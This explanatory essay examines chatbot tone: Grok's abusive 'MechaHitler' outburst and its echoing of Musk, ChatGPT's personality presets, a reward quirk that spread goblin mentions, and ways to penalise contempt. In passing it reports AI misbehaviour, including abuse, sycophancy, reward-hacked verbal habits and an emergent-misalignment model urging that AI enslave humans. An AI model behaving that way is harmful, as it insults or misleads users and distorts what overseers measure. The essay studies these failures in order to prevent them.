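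The New York Times reported that xAI restored that last instruction on 15 July, after a short absence. The difference may be because xAI publishes separate prompts for its chat assistant and for the account on X. Either way, the company soon restored the instruction, while treating the hostile tone as a fault. Its owner and developers seem to have wanted edgy opinions without the abuse that had come with them.

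Some users wanted the abuse back. Engadget describes "trolls" who criticised the fix and called for the return of MechaHitler. One user complained that Grok had been lobotomised, as Sydney's admirers had said of Sydney. Grok's account replied that xAI had fixed a bug. These posts show that some people enjoyed the outburst, or at least said they did, but the posts came after it and so did not cause it.

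The publicity soon affected Grok 4's answers too. When people asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the joke and answered "MechaHitler". xAI also said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that when people asked for Grok 4's opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or the company had said and tried to match it. Grok could therefore repeat Musk's view on a subject without anyone instructing it to. xAI then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

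### Grok from late 2025 to 2026

xAI did use its audience's preferences when it developed Grok 4.1. For two weeks in November 2025 it quietly gave the model to some users, ran blind comparisons on live traffic and used the feedback to refine Grok's behaviour. Users preferred the new version to its predecessor. A reviewer at Gizmodo described it as more "eager to please", with more emotional and accommodating answers.

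This is the closest thing to a direct record of audience reward in Grok's history, and the persona became more agreeable, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI added users' ratings to its training. The effect of audience reward is hard to isolate, though, because xAI had also set out to improve the model's emotional intelligence and the comparisons covered whole answers, not just tone. Around the same time, Grok began to praise Musk excessively and ranked him as "the world's top human".

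In 2026 Grok, now a SpaceX product, still produced offensive posts, some of them aimed at Musk. In August, IBTimes UK reported that people had used the text in their profiles to make Grok post offensive claims about him. This resembles Tay's downfall, in which users supplied the words and the chatbot published them. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes Grok criticising Musk in November for the company he was keeping on X. Musk probably wanted neither, so his taste does not determine everything Grok writes.

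### Who summons Grok, and what do they ask for?

Most people who address Grok on X want information. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 interactions in English between August and November 2025 and used an AI model to sort the requests into one or more categories.

| Type of request | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| General information | 51.0% |
| Checking a fact | 21.7% |
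| Support for the user's argument | 18.9% |
| Debate with Grok | 13.5% |
| Creative requests | 12.4% |
| Criticism of Grok | 7.9% |
| Praise for Grok | 3.9% |

The researchers also collected 31,111 profiles of people who had called on Grok. Three-quarters of these users had posted at least 1,000 times, but half had 184 followers or fewer. The profiles did not record age, gender or education, so they can't show whether Grok attracts the groups that asked for less politeness in PRISM.

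Shifting Grok's politics towards its owner's did not make it side reliably with users who shared them. In interactions with people whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism, Grok acted as an advocate for the user's side 30.5% of the time, compared with 19.4% overall, but it also acted as an adversary more often (16.9% against 12.2%). Conservative users often treated it as biased towards liberal views, even after the July changes.

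An adversary in this sense disagrees with the user, usually over facts, but isn't necessarily rude. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in Grok, which often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts" but apologised when it recognised a mistake. Grok was therefore neither deferential nor abrasive with many people.

Most users called on Grok only once, according to *Asking Grok* (2026). Returning users debated with it in 18.6% of their requests, a higher share than among one-time users. If a developer trained Grok to maximise return visits, the model would learn disproportionately from people who like to argue. That could make it more combative, though not necessarily insulting.

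### Requests for insults

Grok's abusive replies usually begin with something a user wrote. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, software that flags toxic language. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, and three people then read those. Of the flagged replies, 63 were in the category for insults, roughly one in every 6,500 of Grok's replies.

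The readers found that toxicity was rarely unprompted. Sometimes users asked for a character. One wanted a message about floods in Nepal translated into the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curses. At other times Grok copied the user's language. After one person swore at it, Grok swore throughout its explanation of why a dead animal's feet were twitching in boiling water. Both answers are edgy, but neither insults the user. Another reply was abrasive and mocked someone for "outsourcing your shitposting to an AI".

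The researchers acknowledge that the true rate may be higher, because X may have removed the worst posts before they could be collected. Their dataset covers July 2025, the month of the MechaHitler episode, yet the software found no threats or attacks on people's identity. The count therefore doesn't show how bad Grok was at its worst. It gives a better idea of Grok's behavior on an ordinary day, when vulgar answers were uncommon and users had generally invited them.

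A public request can also have a victim who did not agree to it. Mei and colleagues saw people ask Grok to reproach other users for hate speech or toxic behaviour, and it typically did. A request for a vulgar roast of someone else in the conversation can have the same problem.

### Did sharpness win Grok an audience?

Grok's replies attract little attention. Mei and colleagues found that half had 20 views or fewer after two days, and about three-quarters had no likes. In Migliarini and colleagues' sample, Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. Grok's replies averaged 0.78 likes in the first sample and 38.8 in the second, probably because the second contains busier conversations.

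Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's replies get little reaction partly because their tone is neutral, since strong emotions help posts spread on social media. If they are right, a sharper Grok would get more of a reaction, but they did not test this by comparing its rude replies with its polite ones. The weak reaction may also be because Grok lacks a human reputation and people often call on it hours after a conversation has started, when most readers have moved on.

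No public figures seem to show whether Grok gained or lost users when its manner became sharper. Mei and colleagues began collecting data five weeks after the July outburst, so they have no earlier data for comparison. Migliarini and colleagues' dataset includes July, but they sampled fewer conversations that month, so their monthly totals reflect this choice as well as Grok's popularity. Use rose sharply at the end of August 2025, after Grok's account posted a marketing video that received more than 78 million views. A rise in use after a change of persona could just as easily have come from publicity.

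People outside X seem to like Grok's answers more than its style. In HUMAINE, where people in the UK and the US compared 28 models, Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance but 8th on both communication style and fluidity. Petrova and colleagues defined communication style broadly, to include language, tone, personality and amount of detail. Eighth place is still well above the middle, and overall, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were in a close group just below the top two.

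Petrova and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models, and used the default settings. Their raters therefore talked to Grok without the X account's instructions, and away from the onlookers and hostile threads on X. In 71.5% of conversations, participants were asking for information, which is unlikely to provoke insults. To learn whether Grok's public manner pleases or repels people, researchers would have to give similar raters the same model with and without the instructions it follows on X.

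## Do optional personalities affect the default one?

Optional personalities can affect the default one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be playful for people who chose its Nerdy personality, and the model began mentioning goblins to people who had not chosen it. There is no comparable evidence of rudeness spreading from a sarcastic personality, although ChatGPT has offered one since August 2025. Insults are easier to notice than mentions of goblins, and other parts of training discourage them, but milder sarcasm could spread without anyone measuring it.

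### ChatGPT's presets from 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it gave ChatGPT users four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It revised the menu on 12 November, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The last column of the table shows the line-up described in Komando's October 2026 article, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*.

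| August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical |
| Robot | Efficient | Efficient |
| Listener | Friendly | Friendly |
| Nerd | Nerdy | Withdrawn in March |
| – | Professional, Candid, Quirky | Professional, Candid, Quirky |

Efficient and Friendly seem to be new names for Robot and Listener, because OpenAI barely changed the descriptions. For example, OpenAI describes both Listener and Friendly as reflecting the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit".

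In December 2025 OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, none of which adds mockery. Turning warmth down should remove some friendly remarks, which may make an answer blunter but should not make it insulting.

In November 2025 OpenAI mentioned Cynical and Nerdy together as "still available", after the main presets, but it later withdrew only Nerdy. Cynical is still fairly sharp. When a user asks about teaching a raccoon to use a tennis racket, OpenAI's sample answer calls the idea "your strange little Wimbledon fantasy", which most people would take as teasing.

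OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people choose each preset. The nearest figure is Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's responses, 2.5%, which may differ from its share of users. If Nerdy's users each received twice as many responses as everyone else, only about 1.3% of users would have chosen it. Komando writes that almost nobody she knows has changed the style settings, but that is one person's impression.

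Without a usage figure for Cynical, we can't infer much about its popularity from the fact that OpenAI kept it. Even a rarely used preset could have a large audience, since 1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT in late 2025 is eight million. Those people would have asked for sarcasm, so their choice would be a poor reason to give it to everyone else.

### Why OpenAI offers a choice

OpenAI had trouble pleasing everyone with one persona. In April 2025 users complained that GPT-4o was sucking up to them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). By August some had the opposite complaint about GPT-5, calling it "cold" or "blunt" (Fortune, 2025).

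OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a warmer GPT-5 that most users would not find as "annoying" as GPT-4o. In a post quoted by The Independent, he added that the company needed "more per-user customization of model personality". On 15 August OpenAI made the default persona warmer by adding small acknowledgements, such as "Good question". It found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. Some users disliked this change too, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

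The complaints don't show how many people wanted more warmth, because they came only from those who spoke up. Tone was also only one of several grievances. OpenAI had hidden GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, though it soon brought the older model back. Users also said that GPT-5's answers were sometimes slower and shorter, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Promises a ‘Warmer’ GPT-5 After User Backlash*, and a short answer can seem cold even when its wording is friendly. Altman acknowledged that some users wanted humour and emojis while others wanted "cold logic".

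People were objecting to a model that OpenAI described as "too reserved and professional", which is much milder than contemptuous. An insulting default would probably have drawn more objections.

OpenAI executive Fidji Simo gave the company's fullest explanation in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay published when it expanded the presets in November. Simo wrote that user research had found that some people wanted extremely direct, neutral answers and others wanted empathy and conversation. Most wanted both at different times, from a single assistant that adapted its tone to the subject. The essay gives no numbers, but the finding resembles that of the earlier survey, in which employees wanted much more empathy from a chatbot for wellbeing than from one for coding.

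A preset only partly meets this need. Someone who likes Cynical for brainstorming may not want it after a bereavement, and may not think to change the setting first. Simo defended presets by arguing that many people prefer simple choices to many controls. She also warned against letting users customise a model so that it never disagrees with them. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would not be good for her.

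OpenAI has also kept adjusting the default persona. In January 2026 it changed the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Another March update cut back on caveats and overly declarative phrasing in response to user feedback, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI did not attribute any of these changes to the presets, but the changes make it hard for outsiders to tell what effect the presets have had.

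### Sharp-tongued options from other companies

Other companies also let users choose a sharper manner. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Real Talk, a style for its Copilot assistant meant to challenge users' assumptions. Amazon offers adults a Sassy style for Alexa+. Real Talk is mainly about disagreement and Sassy about sarcasm, so neither has to be abrasive. xAI's "unhinged" mode for Grok sounds as if it might be abrasive.

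An optional style may still be part of the training behind every user's answers, even though it is left out of the instructions for users who don't choose it.

### How ChatGPT picked up goblins

A preset can consist entirely of instructions, which should affect only the conversations that include them. But OpenAI also trained its models to perform the Nerdy personality well, and training changes the model itself.

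OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

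The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. This time the company compared personalities and found that Nerdy, with 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, accounted for 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining third. The average Nerdy answer therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average answer in any other style:

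(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy instructions partly explain this. They told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness, but the parts that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins.

To find out where the goblins came from, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness in general but had accidentally rewarded mentioning these creatures.

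This still didn't explain the goblins in other styles, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. So the company tracked how often goblins and gremlins appeared during training, both with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The same proportional increase can look very different to different users. Suppose 780 of every 100,000 Nerdy answers mention a goblin, compared with 10 of every 100,000 other answers. If both rates triple, Nerdy users see 2,340 per 100,000 and everyone else sees 30. The habit has then spread to the default persona, but most people who use the default will not see a goblin mentioned for a long time.

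OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The timing and the biased reward support this, but OpenAI does not report training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates. It would have had to raise them at the same time and by a similar amount.

### How the habit outlived the preset

Developers often train a new model on answers that an earlier one wrote. Suppose a model writes ten answers about why bread rises, and two of them compare yeast to goblins. If the Nerdy reward is higher for those two, the model will write more answers like them, until perhaps four in ten include a goblin. If the developer then trains a successor on the model's answers, the successor learns that goblins are a normal part of explaining bread, even if it never receives the Nerdy reward.

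OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons seemed to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the habit could persist without the preset, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from reused answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly as well.

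OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default personality, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. At the time, OpenAI said only that it wanted to simplify the options and improve the quality of responses. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress goblins in the Codex version.

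A single mention of a creature is weak evidence of the habit. For example, OpenAI's help page has a sample answer for the Friendly preset that calls a raccoon with a tennis racket a "fuzzy chaos gremlin". This might be a trace of the same training, or just a reasonable description of the raccoon.

### Could contempt spread in the same way?

The goblins show that a reward for one preset can affect answers when that preset is off, much as Meta's reward for hearts changed its chatbot's tone with everyone. If OpenAI rewarded sarcasm for users of the Cynical preset, the default persona could become a little more sarcastic too.

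Users and developers would discourage contempt more than mentions of goblins. A single goblin can be charming, so users have little reason to report it, and few developers would think to penalise it in advance. An insult is more likely to earn a thumbs-down, a complaint from a tester or a low safety score. If these penalties outweigh the reward for sarcasm, training will make insults rarer.

Cynical is also less contemptuous. OpenAI wants the preset to tease without being hostile, so dry asides are most likely to spread to the default personality. The preset's sample answers include a weary "Fine" in response to a request for a space game and a description of photosynthesis as "frankly showing off". Few users would mind either if it appeared occasionally in a default answer.

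Experiments on other traits suggest that a model is less likely to adopt a trained behaviour by default if the training instructions ask for it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, while instructing it to always speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. Because the instruction had asked only for Spanish, the model learned to use Spanish when told to but capitals by default.

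*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, found a similar pattern with more serious behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then became hostile in some unrelated conversations, even arguing that AI should enslave humans. The model did not become hostile when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

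The goblins fit this pattern, since the Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness but apparently not for goblins. By the same logic, the sarcasm that the Cynical instructions request should mostly stay with Cynical. Contempt, which OpenAI does not ask for, might spread to the default personality, like the capitals, if the reward for Cynical accidentally favoured answers that belittle the user.

This comparison is limited because both experiments trained models on example answers, whereas the Nerdy reward scored answers the model wrote itself. Playfulness may also have spread along with the mentions of goblins without anyone counting it, because a general change of tone is harder to count than a word.

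That difficulty would also make contempt harder to remove. OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but a contemptuous line such as "Did you plan this on a napkin?" contains no insulting word to search for. Filtering out "napkin" would delete a lot of harmless text and still miss most of the contempt.

### How presets could change the votes

Presets could also affect the default by changing who votes on its answers. In the earlier example, 15% of users enjoyed mockery and the brash answer got 47.5% of the votes. If a third of those users switched to a cynical preset, fans of mockery would make up about 10.5% of the people still using the default, and the brash answer's share would fall to 45.3%, making the default slightly more polite.

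The effect could reverse if the developer pooled votes from both groups without recording which preset each person was using. People who choose Cynical presumably vote for good sarcasm. A reward model trained without the preset information might learn that users in general like sarcasm, and score it higher in default conversations too. OpenAI has not said whether it pools votes this way.

### What measurement would settle it?

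ChatGPT has offered a cynical preset for more than a year, but its effect on the default persona is hard to see from outside OpenAI. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described ChatGPT using the f-word, unprompted, to condemn an anime character's behaviour. The article adds that the reporter's colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed similar swearing. The reporter had already said "God damn" in the conversation, so ChatGPT may have been matching the user's tone. The swearing was also edgy rather than abrasive, and a few anecdotes can't show whether a preset contributed.

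A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the reward for the Cynical preset, then asking both the same ordinary questions with no preset selected. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would judge whether it was sarcastic or contemptuous, and whether any contempt was aimed at the user or at someone else. The developer could then add some of these answers to the next model's training data and repeat the test to see whether the trait persisted as the goblins did.

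In 2024, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests under different users' names and found very small differences in tone that users had not requested. The study tested names, not personality presets, but it shows that a developer can detect slight changes in manner by holding the request constant.

Contempt would probably be rare in both copies, so the test would need many answers. Suppose the reward for Cynical raised the rate of contemptuous default answers from 1 to 3 in every 100,000. With 100,000 answers from each copy, the developer would expect one contemptuous answer from the first and three from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million from each, it would expect 10 and 30, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

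Nobody could read two million answers, so the developer would need an automated judge to flag suspicious ones. If the judge wrongly flagged one polite answer in every thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms per copy and hide the 20 extra insults. People would therefore have to check the roughly 2,000 flagged answers, which is manageable. They would also need to read a sample of the answers that passed, because a judge that looks for rude words would miss the answer about the napkin.

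## How can developers serve divided tastes without an abrasive default?

Developers can keep the default persona civil by penalising contempt separately from bluntness, and let people who enjoy a sharper style choose it. Changing how votes are counted is less dependable, because a rule meant to protect minority tastes can make the default more abrasive. Written principles help if the developer also checks each new version for insults before releasing it.

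### Reward candour but not contempt

In a pairwise comparison, someone who prefers the contemptuous bookshop answer for its frankness also votes for its insult. A developer could instead ask raters separately whether the advice is sound, whether the answer states its doubts plainly, and whether it shows contempt for the user or anyone else. The developer could then train a reward model on the ratings for each question and decide how much weight to give each one.

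In the earlier example, 30% of raters enjoy mockery and the brash answer wins 55% of the votes. Its reward is 0.20 higher than the polite answer's, so subtracting 0.5 for contempt would make it 0.30 lower. With β at 0.1, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the brash one about 5% of the time instead of 88%.

Developers can penalise contempt without adding warmth, which can cause problems of its own. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with empathy, informal language and validation, without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions.

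| Questions about | Average rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase for any of these four sets.

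The warm models fell further behind the original models when users expressed sadness (a gap of 11.9 points) or stated a wrong belief (11 points). In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Anger made no significant difference to the gap.

The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, to check whether any retraining would have done the same harm. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Two of the three performed about as well as before, so cold training seems mostly to have avoided the harm of warm training rather than improved accuracy.

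"Cold" here meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which is close to blunt. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a model to insult anyone. Their results are a good reason to reduce flattery, but no reason to think contempt would make a model more accurate. "Eight months is short" already gives the useful warning, and the napkin joke adds no information.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in their most sycophantic version, but their results don't replicate the warmth experiment, because that version was instructed never to say the user was wrong. The warmth experiment is more worrying in this respect because the instructions for rewriting its responses were to preserve their factual accuracy.

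Warmth may not always reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, but they leave open whether either would work. Developers can also target flattery alone. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans to make it more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The notice does not report how much the flattery fell or whether people found the new version colder.

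The main difficulty with separate scores is that raters may mistake frankness for contempt, as the objective version's lower marks for respect in Naveed and Fain's study suggest. Suppose raters judge a blunt answer to be a quarter as contemptuous as an insult. Its reward would then fall by 0.125, and at β = 0.1 the odds of the model giving it rather than an equally good polite answer would fall by a factor of about 3.5. The developer would have removed much of the model's frankness along with the insults. It could reduce this risk by showing raters the same advice in blunt and contemptuous forms and checking that they give the two different contempt scores.

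### Count the votes differently

A developer can also keep the pairwise votes but combine them differently. The simplest way is to *reweight* the raters to match the audience. Suppose people who enjoy mockery make up 30% of raters but only 15% of users. The developer would halve the weight of each fan's votes and increase everyone else's by about a fifth. The brash answer's share would fall from 55% to 47.5%, and at β = 0.1, a model that started with even odds of giving either answer would give the brash one 27% of the time.

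To reweight ratings so that they represent users, a developer has to know which raters enjoy mockery, and age and gender would barely help identify them. The developer would have to ask both its raters and a representative sample of users whether they enjoy mockery, and some people's choices would contradict their answers. Reweighting would change nothing if 30% of users really do enjoy mockery.

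Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a *distribution* of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that some people love and others dislike has a wide distribution. The developer can then train on the low end, such as the 20th percentile, so that an answer has to be tolerable to almost everyone to score well. In their experiments, scoring answers this way made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks.

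Whether it would keep the bookshop answer polite depends on whether the fans love the insult or find politeness unbearable. Their votes imply only that they value the brash answer 2.2 points more than the polite one.

| What the fans feel | Polite answer: majority, fans | Brash answer: majority, fans | 20th percentile: polite, brash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They love the insult | 0, 0 | −0.4, 2.2 | 0, −0.4 |
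| They can't stand politeness | 0, −2.2 | −0.4, 0 | −2.2, −0.4 |

The polite answer wins in the first case and the brash one in the second, although both cases produce the same votes. A comparison shows only the difference between two answers, so to tell the cases apart, the developer would have to ask how much people like each answer on its own.

A third method is to train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues did this by learning a separate reward for each group of raters. They reported that the method raised minority groups' win rates by over 33% without making the majority worse off.

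With the 70/30 audience, however, this method could favour insults. The fans prefer a polite default to a brash one only 10% of the time, while the majority prefers a brash default 40% of the time. The worst-served group therefore does better with the brash default, so the method selects it, even though sparing the fans some boredom would mean mocking people who mostly want politeness.

The same rule can be valuable for deciding what counts as offensive. In the example of the joke about a regional accent, it protected people with that accent from a majority who didn't mind. A developer could use group protection to set the limits of acceptable humour, exclude contemptuous answers from the default, and only then look for the civil style that best serves the worst-off group. That group might prefer a blunt style to a warm one, and the developer could provide it without insulting anyone by default.

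### Let people choose for themselves

With personalisation, developers don't have to choose one style for everyone. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, 2023) proposes three tiers: restrictions that nobody can change, rules that a provider sets for its own product, and users' own preferences within those limits. For tone, the first tier could rule out abuse of other people. A homework app could use the second to turn off roasts for everybody. Elsewhere, an adult could use the third to ask for harsh jokes at their own expense.

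If a user who has chosen a sharp style is furious with his sister, the model might reply, "You've rehearsed this speech in the shower, haven't you? Ring her before you add a second act." The model teases him because he chose that style, but it treats his sister as it would under any other setting.

A setting like this is safer than inferring someone's preference from their reactions. Suppose a developer trained a separate model for each fan of mockery, and one fan chose the brash answer over the polite one 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, that fan's model would give the brash answer at odds of more than three billion to one. The fan would almost never get the polite answer, even though they chose it one time in ten, perhaps when they were ill or had just lost a job.

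Memory systems have a similar problem with context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether AI assistants could learn how people want to be helped, including in what tone. They simulated four users based on television characters, each with 14 kinds of preference at work and in personal life. The assistants had to work out these preferences from the users' reactions over 99 sessions spanning four months.

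For 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference, the right setting at work differed from the right one at home. Assistants that retrieved relevant pieces of past conversations did no better than assistants with no memory. Storing memories in files improved accuracy, but the assistants then applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even when given the right preference, assistants often responded in their default way. The experiment suggests that developers should not rely on memory alone to keep a joking style out of the wrong setting. It doesn't show how often that would happen, because the users were simulated and tone was only one of many preferences.

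In October 2026, OpenAI added rules to its Model Spec on how models should remember and use preferences. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a request made in one situation should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model should also consider who will read the result. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. By the same reasoning, a model that insults a user who enjoys it in private should leave insults out of an email it drafts to that user's client.

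The most serious objection to personalisation is that it could reinforce each user's hostility. Kirk and colleagues list polarisation among the risks. A person who enjoys hearing a colleague mocked may reward the model for it and get more of it, without ever hearing an objection. Pooled training at least includes feedback from people who disapprove.

This risk seems manageable if users can personalise only how the model addresses them. It is much greater if the model also learns whom each user likes to see insulted. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related case from OpenAI's Spec, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise that possibility and help them reflect, while leaving the decision to them. A sharp persona could do the same, but the developer would have to check whether training it had affected the default, as happened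 with the goblins.

### Write the manners down

A developer can also set its own principles for the model's default manner, publish them and train the model to follow them. Audience reactions then matter less, because an insult violates those principles even if it wins votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such principles, but the two companies treat tone differently.

OpenAI used to prescribe its models' style in some detail. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the default as warm, empathetic and helpful. In October 2026 the company retired most of its detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following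 social norms and attending to the circumstances of anyone affected, so it should extend to people other than the user.

Mowshowitz notes that the revision dropped "kindness", along with sections called "love humanity" and "be curious". He considers this a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The change does not permit the model to be cruel, since the rules about harm and care remain, but it leaves more of the default manner to people's preferences. The result is personalisation if each user's own preference decides, but if OpenAI estimates preferences from pooled votes, it again faces the problems of a divided audience.

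OpenAI wants the model to approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to take a side, but it should not take one on a guess about what they would like to hear. The Spec also warns against optimising for "immediate approval", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

How a user can get a model to be rude depends on the rank of the rule that rudeness would break. Mowshowitz explains that a user can override user-level principles only by asking explicitly, while context alone can override the weaker guidelines. Asking for a roast is explicit enough in either case, so the distinction matters mainly for people who never ask. If OpenAI treated teasing as a guideline, a model might tease someone just because they seemed likely to enjoy it.

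Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the October revision made the two approaches differ more. Anthropic asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest or flattering people. Users can ask for profanity or for blunt, even harsh, feedback, but the limits on discriminatory jokes about other people still apply.

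Anthropic and OpenAI both let users request harshness that would be wrong as a default. Anthropic describes the intended default character more explicitly, which should make it easier to recognise a drift towards contempt as a failure. OpenAI's approach gives the model more room to suit people whose idea of good manners differs from the company's.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In OpenAI's compliance tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, but a model could score well overall and still have a problem with tone, because the Spec covers many other things. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's specification has combined explicit safety limits with subjective traits such as empathy and "rational optimism". People can more easily agree on whether a model gave forbidden instructions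 than on whether it was kind.

People may reasonably object that a company is imposing its own manners on hundreds of millions of users. A tone that its staff in San Francisco find friendly may seem gushing to users in Hamburg. A rule against condescension also depends on someone's idea of what is condescending, and users don't get a vote on the rule just because the company publishes it.

A developer that relies on votes still makes its own judgments when it chooses the raters, writes their guidelines, sets the weights and decides which version to release. Written principles make some of those choices visible, so people can argue with them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance.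 Independent scrutiny is at an early stage. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing model specs and listed eight open problems.

The reply that users can change the persona is weaker for people who never open the settings, because they see only the default. It is at least easier for the company to justify imposing its manners on them if its rule is modest. A rule such as "Do not show contempt for someone who hasn't asked for it" still allows models to be formal, breezy, blunt or affectionate.

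### Test each release for contempt

A release test should run the model with the system prompt, memory and default settings that users will get. The developer should give the current and new versions the same conversations, including ordinary requests, plans with an obvious flaw, complaints about a relative, public threads where people are mocking someone, and explicit requests for a roast. Raters who don't know which version wrote an answer would score bluntness, disagreement and contempt separately, and record whom any contempt was aimed at.

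A single contempt score could miss a change of target. Suppose the results for ordinary conversations looked like this:

| Contemptuous answers per 100,000 | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the user | 40 | 10 |
| Aimed at someone else | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The total number of insults hasn't changed, and users would probably like the new version better because it insults them less. But it insults other people four times as often, which is what a developer might expect after training a model to take its users' side.

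The developer should also report results by group. Suppose 4% of 2,000 testers object to the current version's jokes. With the new version, 44% of the 100 testers who have a regional accent object, but only 4% of the others do, so the overall figure rises only to 6%. To limit false alarms, the developer should choose the groups beforehand and make each one large enough to measure. It should also ask testers in advance whether they enjoy being teased. If a new style pleases only those who do, the developer should make it one of the optional personalities.

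Developers need a longer comparison as well as immediate ratings. They could randomly assign 1,000 people to each version and follow everyone for eight weeks, including those who leave.

| After eight weeks | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People still using it | 800 | 600 |
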